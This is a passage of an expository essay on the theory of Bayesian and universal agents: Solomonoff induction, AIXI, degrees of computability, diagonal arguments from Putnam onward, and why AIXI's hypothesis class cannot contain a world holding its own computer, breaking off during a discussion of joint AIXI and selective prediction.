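# Reflective oracles and the limits of an agent's model of itself

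## Bayesian agents, hypothesis classes and degrees of computability

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that gives a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about its world, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the actions with the best expected result. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of possible worlds to which it gives positive probability at the start. In universal artificial intelligence, a branch of theory that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded around 2000, this class includes every world that a computer program could generate. The standard agent of the theory is AIXI.

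The claim at issue here is that AIXI's hypothesis class, despite its size, does not include a world containing the machine on which AIXI runs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain that AIXI is at a higher level of incomputability than the environments in its class, so the process that produces its actions is not among its hypotheses. If the claim is right, AIXI without an oracle cannot work out its own actions from a full physical model of itself. They also identify a way around this problem, the *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. With such an oracle, the agent and its environments are at the same level. Judging this mathematical claim requires some definitions.

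### A mixture and one update

Let each hypothesis $\nu$ be a rule that gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to every finite string of observations $x$, and let $w(\nu)$ be the prior weight of that hypothesis, with all weights positive and summing to 1. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted sum

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x).$$

The agent uses $\xi$ as its forecast. After seeing $x$, it expects the symbol $a$ next with probability $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$.

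Take a coin that shows 1 or 0, and two hypotheses. Under the first the coin is fair; under the second it shows 1 nine times in ten. The agent starts with weight 0.75 on the fair coin and 0.25 on the biased one, so its forecast for a 1 is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. The coin shows 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to this outcome and divides by the forecast:

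$$w(\nu\mid x)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

The fair coin's weight falls to 0.375/0.6 = 0.625, and the biased coin's weight rises to 0.225/0.6 = 0.375. The predicted probability of another 1 is now 0.65. After ten 1s in a row, the biased coin's weight is more than 99 per cent.

Under the same formula, a hypothesis that starts with weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the evidence, because each update only multiplies its current weight.

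### Dominance

None of the terms in the mixture is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For every hypothesis $\mu$ in the class and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x)\;\geq\; w(\mu)\,\mu(x).$$

The mixture always assigns at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that $\mu$ assigns. This property is called *dominance*, and the standard guarantees of Bayesian learning depend on it.

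*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) derives the simplest guarantee, which applies when the true $\mu$ deterministically produces one infinite sequence. Then $\mu$ gives probability 1 to every prefix $x$ of that sequence, so by dominance $\xi(x)$ never falls below $w(\mu)$. Suppose a predictor always guesses the symbol that $\xi$ rates most probable. Whenever the guess is wrong, $\xi$ gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves $\xi(x)$. Since $\xi(x)$ starts at 1, the predictor makes at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ errors, however long the sequence runs. If $\mu$ has a prior weight of 1/1024, for example, the predictor makes at most ten errors.

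In a random world, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ keeps making errors, so the guarantee is about its forecasts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if $\xi$ dominates the true $\mu$, then with probability one the forecasts of $\xi$ and $\mu$ converge for every event, including events about the whole infinite future. Leike illustrates this with the sentence "all ravens are black". No finite number of black ravens can prove it, but if the true world only ever produces black ravens, the sentence's probability under a dominating mixture tends to 1.

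All of this requires the hypothesis class to contain the truth. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to what is actually the case, including the strategies of other agents. In machine learning it is usually called *realizability*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the condition is harder to satisfy in games. For a lone learner, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can usually assume it without contradiction. In a game, the assumption can be inconsistent because each player's behaviour depends on what that player expects of the others.

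One guarantee still holds when the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster loses $\log_2(1/p)$ points whenever an event to which it gave probability $p$ happens. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $\mu$ in the class by at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$, whatever the source of the data. So the agent predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, but how good that is depends on the class. If the coin above shows 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, the weight moves to the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent keeps forecasting 1/2 even though the sequence follows a simple pattern.

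Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures: probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages or of hidden variables may be arbitrarily wrong, the agent may misidentify causes, and the posterior may oscillate forever. This oscillation occurs, for example, if an agent's only two hypotheses are that a coin shows 1 with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the coin is fair. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between the hypotheses, so the odds follow a random walk, and the agent swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

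### Solomonoff induction

The obvious remedy is to use a larger class. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including everything that a program can generate. This requires a small change to the notion of probability, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another.

Consider a program that prints a 1, flips a coin, and then either prints 1s forever or falls silent. It gives the string "1" probability 1, the string "11" probability 1/2 and the string "10" probability 0. Half of the probability has gone missing after the first symbol. A *semimeasure* is a probability assignment that tolerates such losses. It gives the empty string at most 1, and it satisfies

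$$\nu(x)\;\geq\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

where an ordinary probability measure would have equality in both places.

Solomonoff's predictor feeds random coin flips, as if they were a program, to a *universal* machine, one that can run any program. The probability of $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth, a 20-bit program about a millionth. One gets an equivalent predictor from a Bayesian mixture over all *lower semicomputable* semimeasures, those that a program can approximate from below, with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ on each, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\nu$. So Solomonoff induction is the mixture of the coin example with a vastly larger class and a preference for short programs. $M$ dominates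 every member of the class, and it is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. The mixture belongs to the class over which it mixes.

The halving argument also applies here. If some 100-bit program prints a sequence, $M$ never drops below $2^{-100}$ on it, so the predictor makes at most 100 errors. A shorter program for the same sequence would improve the bound, though no algorithm can find the shortest one in every case. Leike notes that the forecasts approach certainty more slowly than any computable function, so nobody can compute in advance a time by which the learning will be over.

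### AIXI

Unlike a predictor, AIXI acts as well as observes. At each step $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The next action and the next percept may both depend on the whole history of actions and percepts.

A hypothesis in this setting is an *environment*, for which one writes $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$: the probability that the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ come out when the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ go in. AIXI's mixture has the same form as before,

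$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

with a sum over all lower semicomputable environments. Leike regards the assumption that the true environment belongs to such a class as weak. Current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and he knows of no evidence that the physical universe is not.

The decision rule fits into one formula. With a planning horizon of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

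$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

It is easiest to read from the right. At the last step, average the total reward over the percepts that might follow each action, and keep the best action. Use the resulting values to do the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. The agent maximizes where the choice is its own and averages where it is not. (In this form the rule suits environments that never fall silent. For the others one credits each reward at the step where it arrives and counts everything after the break as zero.)

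This rule leads the agent to explore without a separate instruction to do so. Suppose one lever always pays 0.6, and an untried lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With one pull left, the known lever is better, with an expected payoff of 0.6 rather than 0.5. With two pulls left, the known lever pays 1.2 in total. Trying the other lever first yields 2 if it is good, and 0 followed by 0.6 from the known lever if it is bad. The average is 1.3, so the agent tries the new lever.

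The guarantees for an acting agent are weaker than those for a predictor. Leike shows that, as long as the true environment is in the class, the agent's estimate of the reward it will get from its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) converges to the correct value. There is no similar guarantee for actions it does not take, so an agent that wrongly believes another course of action is worthless may never try it and never discover the mistake. The choice of universal machine shifts a predictor's error bound only by a constant, but a bad choice can be disastrous for AIXI. Under what Leike calls a dogmatic prior, AIXI follows an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy keeps earning rewards above some positive level.

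### The player and the game

The double bar in $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ indicates that each hypothesis $\nu$ assigns probabilities to percepts and takes actions as inputs, so no hypothesis in the class predicts the agent's actions. An agent with hypotheses of this kind is *dualistic*.

Wyeth and Hutter compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant call this player Alexei. He is big enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He has to work out which game it is, but he never has to think about his own brain, and he can treat himself as unchanging. Their other character, Emmy, is playing real life. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, and the action she will take is one of the facts about that world.

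Leike observes that the dualistic picture is accurate for a chess program. But a robot's computer is part of the environment the robot acts on. Whether this matters for AIXI depends partly on whether any of its hypotheses could describe such a computer, which depends on how hard AIXI's decisions are to compute.

### Degrees of computability

Logicians classify incomputable functions by how close a program can come to computing them. Only the lowest levels of this classification matter here.

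A function is *computable* if a program can calculate its value to any requested accuracy and then stop. The two-coin mixture is an example.

A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print an endless, non-decreasing sequence of numbers that converges to it. Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable. An algorithm can approximate it by running all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever some program $p$ has finished printing $x$. The total never exceeds $M(x)$ and gets arbitrarily close to it, but we can't tell how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$ later.

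A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can print guesses that converge to its value but may move in either direction on the way. One example is the probability of the next symbol, $M(xa)/M(x)$, which a predictor needs. The approximations to the numerator and the denominator both rise, so the quotient goes up when the numerator's approximation increases and down when the denominator's does. Leike shows that this quotient is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable, and credits the proof of the second result to Tom Sterkenburg. So although $M$ is a member of its own class, its next-symbol probabilities are one level higher in the computability hierarchy.

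One can stop a limit-computation at any time and use the current guess, without knowing how good it is. Leike treats limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything less computable. A seemingly harmless change can accidentally lose this property. For some universal machines, removing from $M$ every program that eventually stops producing output gives a result that is no longer limit-computable.

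AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Leike gives a limit-computable version that chooses actions whose expected reward is within a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. His upper bound for choosing exactly optimal actions is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, because two actions may be tied, and two sequences of approximations that keep getting closer to each other never establish that the values are equal.

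The upper levels of the ladder can be described in terms of *oracle machines*, which are programs that can query an external device and use its answers. The theory doesn't specify how the device gets them. Alan Turing, who studied these machines, also proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop; this is the halting problem. Demski and Garrabrant liken an oracle to a book of answers. Given a book that answers the halting problem for ordinary programs, a machine can decide exactly those yes-or-no questions that are limit-computable without it. But the book doesn't answer the halting problem for programs that use it. A larger book could, but it would not cover programs that use the larger book. This repeats at every level, so no machine can solve the halting problem for machines of its own type.

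## A predictor facing a world that contains the predictor

Prediction has a similar obstacle, and a predictor as simple as Laplace's rule is enough to demonstrate it. The rule forecasts the next symbol from the counts so far. After $n$ symbols, of which $k$ were 1s, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next symbol being 1. The forecast starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed frequency.

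Suppose the world contains a copy of this predictor. At each step the world runs the copy on the sequence so far and outputs the symbol that the copy rates less probable. If the two symbols tie, it outputs 1.

| Sequence so far | Forecast for a 1 | World outputs | Probability the predictor gave to that symbol | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
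| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/30 |

The alternation goes on forever, because the counts of 0s and 1s are equal after every even number of steps and the 1s are one ahead after every odd number. After twenty steps, the predictor has given the string a probability of about one in 3.9 million. Learning from the data makes its forecasts worse in this world, since always forecasting 1/2 would have given the string a probability of about one in a million.

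Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, use a world of this type as their test case and remark that one could do the same to a real predictor. This requires only an outcome that someone can still change after reading the forecast. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), part of Demski and Garrabrant's series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a map of a road under construction, where the builders see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

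Laplace's rule misses the easy pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, but a predictor that can recognize it would fail too. Suppose the predictor puts half its weight on the alternating sequence and half on Laplace's rule. Its first forecast for a 1 is 3/4. The world now contains this predictor and responds to its forecasts, so the sequence begins with a 0. That refutes the alternating hypothesis, and the predictor falls back on Laplace's rule. The world continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, again outputting the less probable symbol whenever there is one. Any further repair would change the predictor and therefore also the sequence that defeats it.

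### The general case

Let $\xi$ be any Bayesian mixture whose forecasts a program can calculate, and let $z$ be the sequence that its inverting world outputs. By construction, $\xi$ gave each symbol of $z$ a probability of at most 1/2 just before it appeared. The probability of a string is the product of these forecasts, so

$$\xi(z_{1:n})\;\leq\;2^{-n}.$$

Now let $\zeta$ be the hypothesis that the world outputs exactly $z$. It gives probability 1 to every prefix of $z$, so dominance requires

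$$w(\zeta)\;\leq\;\xi(z_{1:n})\;\leq\;2^{-n}\quad\text{for every } n.$$

Zero is the only non-negative number below every $2^{-n}$, so the hypothesis $\zeta$ has no weight in the mixture, and no evidence can give it any. Yet $\zeta$ describes a computable world. Its program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own, because it only has to run the predictor, compare two numbers, and output a symbol.

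This proof has a small gap, because a program cannot always tell whether a computable probability is exactly 1/2. The world can instead calculate the forecast for a 1 to within 0.1, then output 0 if the result is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The predictor's exact probability for the symbol that appears is then at most 0.6. Since $0.6^n$ also shrinks to zero, the conclusion is the same.

The proof also rules out the more modest aim of finding a computable predictor that does about as well as every other computable predictor on any data, even if the true world is not in the class. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) compares this aim with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which requires induction to succeed only where some method would. A mixture over all computable predictors meets this standard, since its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any of them by at most a constant,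 but no program can calculate the mixture. If one could, the mixture would lose at least one point per step on its own inverting sequence $z$, while a computable predictor that always forecasts the next symbol of $z$ would lose nothing, so the gap would eventually exceed any constant.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap was trying to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), a reprint of the 1963 essay, Putnam calls this project misguided and sets out to show that no such definition can be adequate. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be designing a machine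 that could learn any pattern.

Putnam set two conditions for such a machine, which Sterkenburg reconstructs as follows:

1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the machine gives to the pattern's next instance must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.
2. At any point in such a pattern, it must be possible to compute a number of further instances that would bring this probability above 1/2.

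He then described a computable sequence on which no machine can meet both conditions. The world outputs 1s until the machine gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must eventually happen, because "1s from here on" is a computable pattern, and the second condition ensures that the world can find when it happens. The world then outputs a 0 and starts again. The machine gives each 0 a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many 0s, so the first condition fails. Against Laplace's rule, this procedure also produces 1, 0, 1, 0. Later writers usually replace the second condition with the stronger requirement that the machine be computable, which allows the shorter proof above.

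Carnap did not accept that an inductive method has to learn every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law by which exactly the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam answered that scientists could establish the prime-number law with their existing methods, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to establish it too. Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction but makes the hypothesis class much smaller.

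Putnam blamed Carnap's use of probability functions, because he believed another method could meet both conditions. In this method, scientists propose hypotheses from time to time, and one always uses the earliest proposal that still fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will settle on it.

Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, rejects this part of the argument, and I think he is right as far as the mathematics goes.

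The method is computable only if the source of its hypotheses is not counted as part of it. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a source that eventually supplies every one of them is incomputable. A Bayesian with the same source does equally well. If either method has a computable source built in, some computable sequence defeats it. The result therefore limits every rule that turns past data into forecasts, Bayesian or not.

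### Size

People explain the impossibility in at least three ways, one of which is the proof above. The most intuitive is about size. As MIRI puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would already be as big as the whole agent.

A finite memory cannot record the complete state of a world that contains both the memory and at least one further independent bit. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, while such a world has at least $2^{n+1}$, so at least two states of the world must share a record.

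But a hypothesis doesn't have to be a record of this kind. It can be a short program that generates the world, and a program can contain a complete description of itself. This follows from a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, his second recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure $F$ that accepts the text of a program and some input $y$. Kleene proved that there is a program $e$ which, when run on $y$, does exactly what $F$ does with $e$'s own text:

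$$\varphi_e(y)=F(e,y)\quad\text{for every } y,$$

where $\varphi_e(y)$ is the result of running $e$ on $y$.

The program is built from a template with one gap: "Let $s$ be the text [gap]. Insert a quotation of $s$ into the gap in $s$, and apply $F$ to the result." Filling the gap with a quotation of the template itself completes the program. When the program runs, $s$ is the template, so inserting a quotation of $s$ into its gap produces the program's own text. The program contains the template only twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data, so there is no infinite regress.

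Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano note in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that the same technique yields two programs with access to each other's source code. So size does not prevent a predictor from having a full description of a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, but be unable to work out most of the consequences.

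### Cost

If a predictor runs its own source code to work out its next forecast, the copy must run another copy, and so on, so the predictor never produces a forecast. Two programs that each simulate the other get stuck in the same way.

Even without such loops, simulation takes time. Up to two million programs of at most 20 bits output each symbol within a thousand steps. A predictor that runs them all may need two billion steps per symbol, which makes it far too slow to be one of the programs it considers. Fallenstein and colleagues argue more generally that a predictor needs more computing power than an environment to figure out what that environment does.

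This shows that the obvious way of calculating the mixture takes a lot of computation, but not that every way does. Laplace's rule, for example, is equivalent to averaging over every possible bias of a coin, with all biases weighted equally. There are infinitely many of these hypotheses, yet calculating the forecast takes only two counts and a division.

Deriving a definite limit requires the inverting world again. If some program calculated the forecasts of the mixture above in slightly under a thousand steps, and was short enough to leave room for a comparison within the 20 bits, the inverting world would satisfy both limits. It would then have positive weight in the mixture, which the proof shows is impossible. So any program for these forecasts must break at least one limit or come very close to it, though a long program could still be fast.

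### Contradiction

The inverting world gives a stronger result than arguments about size or computing time, because it applies even to predictors with unlimited memory and time. The world itself is consistent, since it just outputs a sequence, and the contradiction comes from assuming that the predictor's class includes it.

A class of hypotheses that leaves out the inverting world can contain its own predictor. For example, the previous section mixed two coins, one fair and one that shows 1 nine times in ten, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. We can add a third hypothesis, under which the world runs this mixture and draws each symbol at random with the probabilities that the mixture forecasts. The new hypothesis gets a weight of 0.5, and the other two weights are halved. The enlarged mixture makes the same forecasts as the old one, starting with 0.6 for a 1, because half of it is the old mixture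 and the other half is a copy. The predictor therefore gives a prior probability of 1/2 to a world that runs the predictor, and if that hypothesis is true, the predictor's forecasts match the true probabilities. No contradiction arises, because the predictor's inverting world, which begins with a 0, is not among the three hypotheses.

No predictor with computable forecasts can have a class that includes every world a program could build from those forecasts. Solomonoff's class includes every computable world and, as the previous section explained, its own mixture $M$. This limit does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor because no program can compute $M$'s forecasts.

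Sterkenburg compares this escape with a standard fact about programs. Suppose a computable list $f_1, f_2, f_3,\dots$ contained every computable function that always returns a number. The function $g(x)=f_x(x)+1$ would also be computable and always return a number, but it would differ from each $f_i$ at input $i$, so it could not be on the list. The argument fails if the list may include programs that sometimes run forever. The program for $g$ is then on the list at some position $i$, and it never stops on input $i$. Semimeasures, with their missing probability, play the same role in prediction as programs that may run forever.

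The escape is only partial, because an agent needs forecasts and not just the probabilities of whole strings. These forecasts are not lower semicomputable, and Putnam's waiting strategy shows why. Suppose a program could approximate them from below. A world could then search through longer and longer runs of 1s for one after which the approximation for another 1 exceeds 1/2. The search always succeeds, because $M$'s probability for a string that continues with 1s never falls below a fixed positive number, which makes its forecast for another 1 tend to 1. The world outputs this run, then a 0, and searches again. This produces a computable sequence on which $M$'s forecast for the wrong symbol exceeds 1/2 infinitely often, contradicting the halving argument, which allows only finitely many such errors.

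Sterkenburg points out that stopping the approximation at some point and using the current guess, as one would in practice, does not help. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole predictor is computable and so has an inverting world. If no computable rule decides, nobody can carry out the procedure.

### Oracles with fixed answers

An oracle for the halting problem makes $M$'s forecasts calculable. For any fraction $q$, one can write a program that adds up the approximation to $M(x)$ and halts if the total ever exceeds $q$. The oracle determines whether this program halts, and therefore whether $M(x)$ is greater than $q$. Repeating this with different fractions gives $M(x)$ to any accuracy. The same method gives $M(x1)$, and dividing $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$ gives the forecast.

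The resulting predictor learns every ordinary computable world. But a world that contains this predictor must also contain its oracle, so it is not an ordinary computable world and is not in the class. Such a world can calculate the predictor's forecasts and do the opposite. Enlarging the class to all programs that use the halting oracle doesn't solve the problem. The new mixture's forecasts depend on whether those programs halt, which only a stronger oracle can determine, so a world that contains the new predictor is again outside the class.

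Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states this for any deterministic oracle $A$. No program with access to $A$ can compute the forecasts of the best mixture over semimeasures that are lower semicomputable with $A$. A stronger oracle $A'$, the Turing jump of $A$, solves the halting problem for programs that use $A$, and a program with access to $A'$ can compute these forecasts. However, no program with access to $A'$ can compute the forecasts of the best mixture for programs with $A'$. The proofs carry over because every step still holds when "a program" is replaced by "a program with access to $A$". Sterkenburg draws the same conclusion for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

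A less ambitious oracle also fails. Fallenstein and colleagues consider one that returns a program's output if there is one, and may return either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever. This would keep a predictor from getting stuck on a hypothesis that never produces output. But by Kleene's theorem, there is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and returns the opposite. This program always halts, so the oracle isn't free to return either value, and any fixed answer it gives is false.

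## AIXI in a world that contains its own computer

Two obstacles keep a world that contains the computer running AIXI out of AIXI's hypothesis class. The first is that its hypotheses take actions as inputs. The second is that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything that happens in the worlds it considers. Removing the first obstacle makes the second one worse.

### Actions as inputs

Suppose AIXI runs on a robot's computer, and the robot stands in front of a mirror. AIXI can learn a lot about this computer, such as the layout of its circuits, how warm it gets and which wires lead to the motors. But a hypothesis $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ must give probabilities to percepts for every sequence of actions, including those that the computer in the mirror would never produce. If the circuits would send "left" to the motors but the hypothesis is given "right" as input, it must still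 predict percepts as if the arm moved right. The agent therefore can't use what it knows about the circuits to work out its own next action, which causes the anvil problem.

Leike and Hutter (2015) warn in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a hypothesis about AIXI's environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, although its notation resembles a conditional probability. For example, a world that always shows the same percept gives that percept sequence probability 1 under every sequence of actions. With two possible actions and ten steps, these probabilities add up to 1024, whereas the probabilities in a joint distribution would add up to 1.

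An advantage of this form is that an environment doesn't have to compute the agent's choices. For example, one line of code can describe a world that shows a 1 when the agent presses 1 and a 0 when it presses 0. Even if the agent presses the buttons in an order that no program could generate, this hypothesis is still computable because it receives the presses as input.

Either obstacle can arise without the other. If a second robot in the room also runs AIXI, the first robot perceives its movements. A hypothesis about the room then has to compute the second robot's choices, even if it takes the first robot's actions as inputs. Conversely, an agent that always presses 1 is trivial to compute, but if its hypotheses take actions as inputs, its computer does not press 1 in any of them.

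### How hard AIXI's choices are to compute

As explained earlier, there is a limit-computable version of AIXI whose choices are within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. This is only an upper bound on how hard that version is to compute. It doesn't show that AIXI is outside its own class, because everything computable is also limit-computable. Showing that would require a lower bound.

Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes AIXI's choices, whichever universal machine defines the prior. Their proof adapts the inverting world to an agent. Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy. Then there is a computable world $\mu$ that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it always receives 0, and its estimate of the policy's future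 reward converges to the true value, 0. But $\mu$ is in the hypothesis class with some positive weight, say 0.001, and this weight can't have fallen, because $\mu$ predicted every percept so far with certainty. AIXI therefore estimates the value of deviating to be at least 0.001. Once its estimate for following the policy drops below 0.001, AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's policy.

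AIXI's environments only have to be lower semicomputable, which is a weaker requirement than being computable, so the proof needs one more step. If AIXI's policy were lower semicomputable, a program could list every correct pair of a history and an action. AIXI takes exactly one action at each history, so the program could find that action by waiting for the pair with that history to appear. The policy would then be computable, which it is not. For the same reason, no environment in the class can reliably display AIXI's next move on a screen. If one did, a program could compute the move by approximating the probability of each possible display from below and waiting until one of them passed 1/2.

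How far above its class AIXI lies depends on the exact definition. Call a policy level 0 if it is computable and level 1 if it is limit-computable, with one more level for each larger halting oracle needed after that. Leike and Hutter obtain these bounds:

| How AIXI counts rewards | Exactly best action | Within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Only in histories that never end, infinite horizon | At most level 3; for some universal machines above level 1 | At most level 2; for some universal machines above level 1 |
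| Only in histories that last the whole lifetime, fixed lifetime | At most level 2; never level 0 | At most level 1; for some universal machines above level 0 |
| As they arrive, either horizon | At most level 2; never level 0 | At most level 1; for some universal machines above level 0 |

The ways of counting rewards differ because some environments may end. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. An agent that counts only endless histories ignores the 1 and takes the 0.01. Hutter originally defined infinite-horizon AIXI this way. Leike and Hutter recommend counting rewards as they arrive, which maximizes expected reward and lowers the bounds.

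Even approximately optimal choices can be incomputable if the universal machine is chosen to make them so. In one such construction, the prior puts weight 1/2 on a rigged world and weight 1/8 on the standard mixture. The rigged world behaves like the standard mixture until the agent observes a run of 1s followed by a 0. The length of the run encodes a program, and the agent then chooses between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the encoded program halts; if it doesn't, the world eventually stops producing output. The values of the two buttons always differ by at least 1/8, so any agent whose choices are within 1/9 of the best must press the button with the higher value, and its choices therefore solve the halting problem.

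The paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the theorem behind this covers only infinite-horizon AIXI with the original way of counting rewards, and again only for specially built universal machines. If AIXI counts rewards as they arrive, the bounds leave open whether its exact choices are limit-computable. For approximate choices, no proof of incomputability covers every universal machine. Exact AIXI is not lower semicomputable for any universal machine, which is enough to exclude it from its own class.

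AIXI is incomputable because it averages over all lower semicomputable worlds, not because it plans. If an agent already knows its world, and that world is computable and always produces another percept, a program can find nearly optimal actions by looking far enough ahead that the remaining discounted rewards are worth less than the allowed error.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

An apparently easy way to remove the first obstacle is to write the whole history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts and apply Solomonoff induction to it. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) recalls thinking he had "brilliantly solved this problem" this way when he began working with Hutter, but he now considers the result a worse theory of intelligence.

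Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Its mixture $\xi_U$ ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures on histories, including those under which a computer inside the world produces the actions. To choose an action, the agent needs forecasts of percepts given actions, and it gets them by conditioning:

$$\xi^U(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\xi_U(e_i\mid a_1e_1\dots a_{i-1}e_{i-1}a_i).$$

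It then plans like AIXI, with $\xi^U$ in place of AIXI's usual mixture. (Self-AIXI, a related agent, keeps separate forecasts for its policy and its environment.)

The agent now conditions on its own actions, so they change the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent presses 1 with probability 0.9 and every press earns a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses 1 with probability 0.1 and no press earns a reward. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so an agent that takes actions as inputs expects 0.5 from both buttons. In the joint mixture, pressing 1 raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, while pressing 0 lowers it to 0.1. The agent therefore prefers to press 1, because doing so is evidence that presses are rewarded. Wyeth and Hutter classify this as a form of evidential decision theory,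 in which an agent treats its choice as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice would cause.

### The copying world

Wyeth and Hutter test whether joint AIXI can still learn in a world where each percept copies the button press. The percept consists only of a reward, so pressing 1 earns a reward of 1 and pressing 0 earns nothing. They prove that the joint mixture fails to learn this rule on some infinite sequence of presses. At infinitely many steps, the probability it assigns to the correct percept is below some fixed number less than 1.

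The probability of the whole percept sequence is the product of these forecasts, so it shrinks to zero. If the number is 0.9, the product falls below one in 37,000 after a hundred such steps. AIXI's usual mixture contains the copying world, so by dominance it always assigns the correct percepts a probability at least as large as that world's prior weight. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's usual mixture, and the learning guarantees that AIXI gets from dominance don't carry over to joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that dominance also fails in the other direction, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes help.

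The paper also mentions another mixture that avoids the loss. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by discarding its forecasts of the actions before taking the weighted sum, so only percepts change the weights. In the example with the generous world, both buttons are again worth 0.5. This mixture dominates both the joint mixture and AIXI's usual one. However, it consists of conditional forecasts, which may not be lower semicomputable even when the joint hypotheses are.

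### Where the probability goes

The failure in the copying world follows from a theorem about prediction that doesn't involve agents. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) ask whether Solomonoff's predictor $M$ can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. In their main example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. They were thinking of classification, where a program must label images. The labels follow a simple rule, but the images may come from a source that no program could describe. They report that experts had tried to answer the question for six years.

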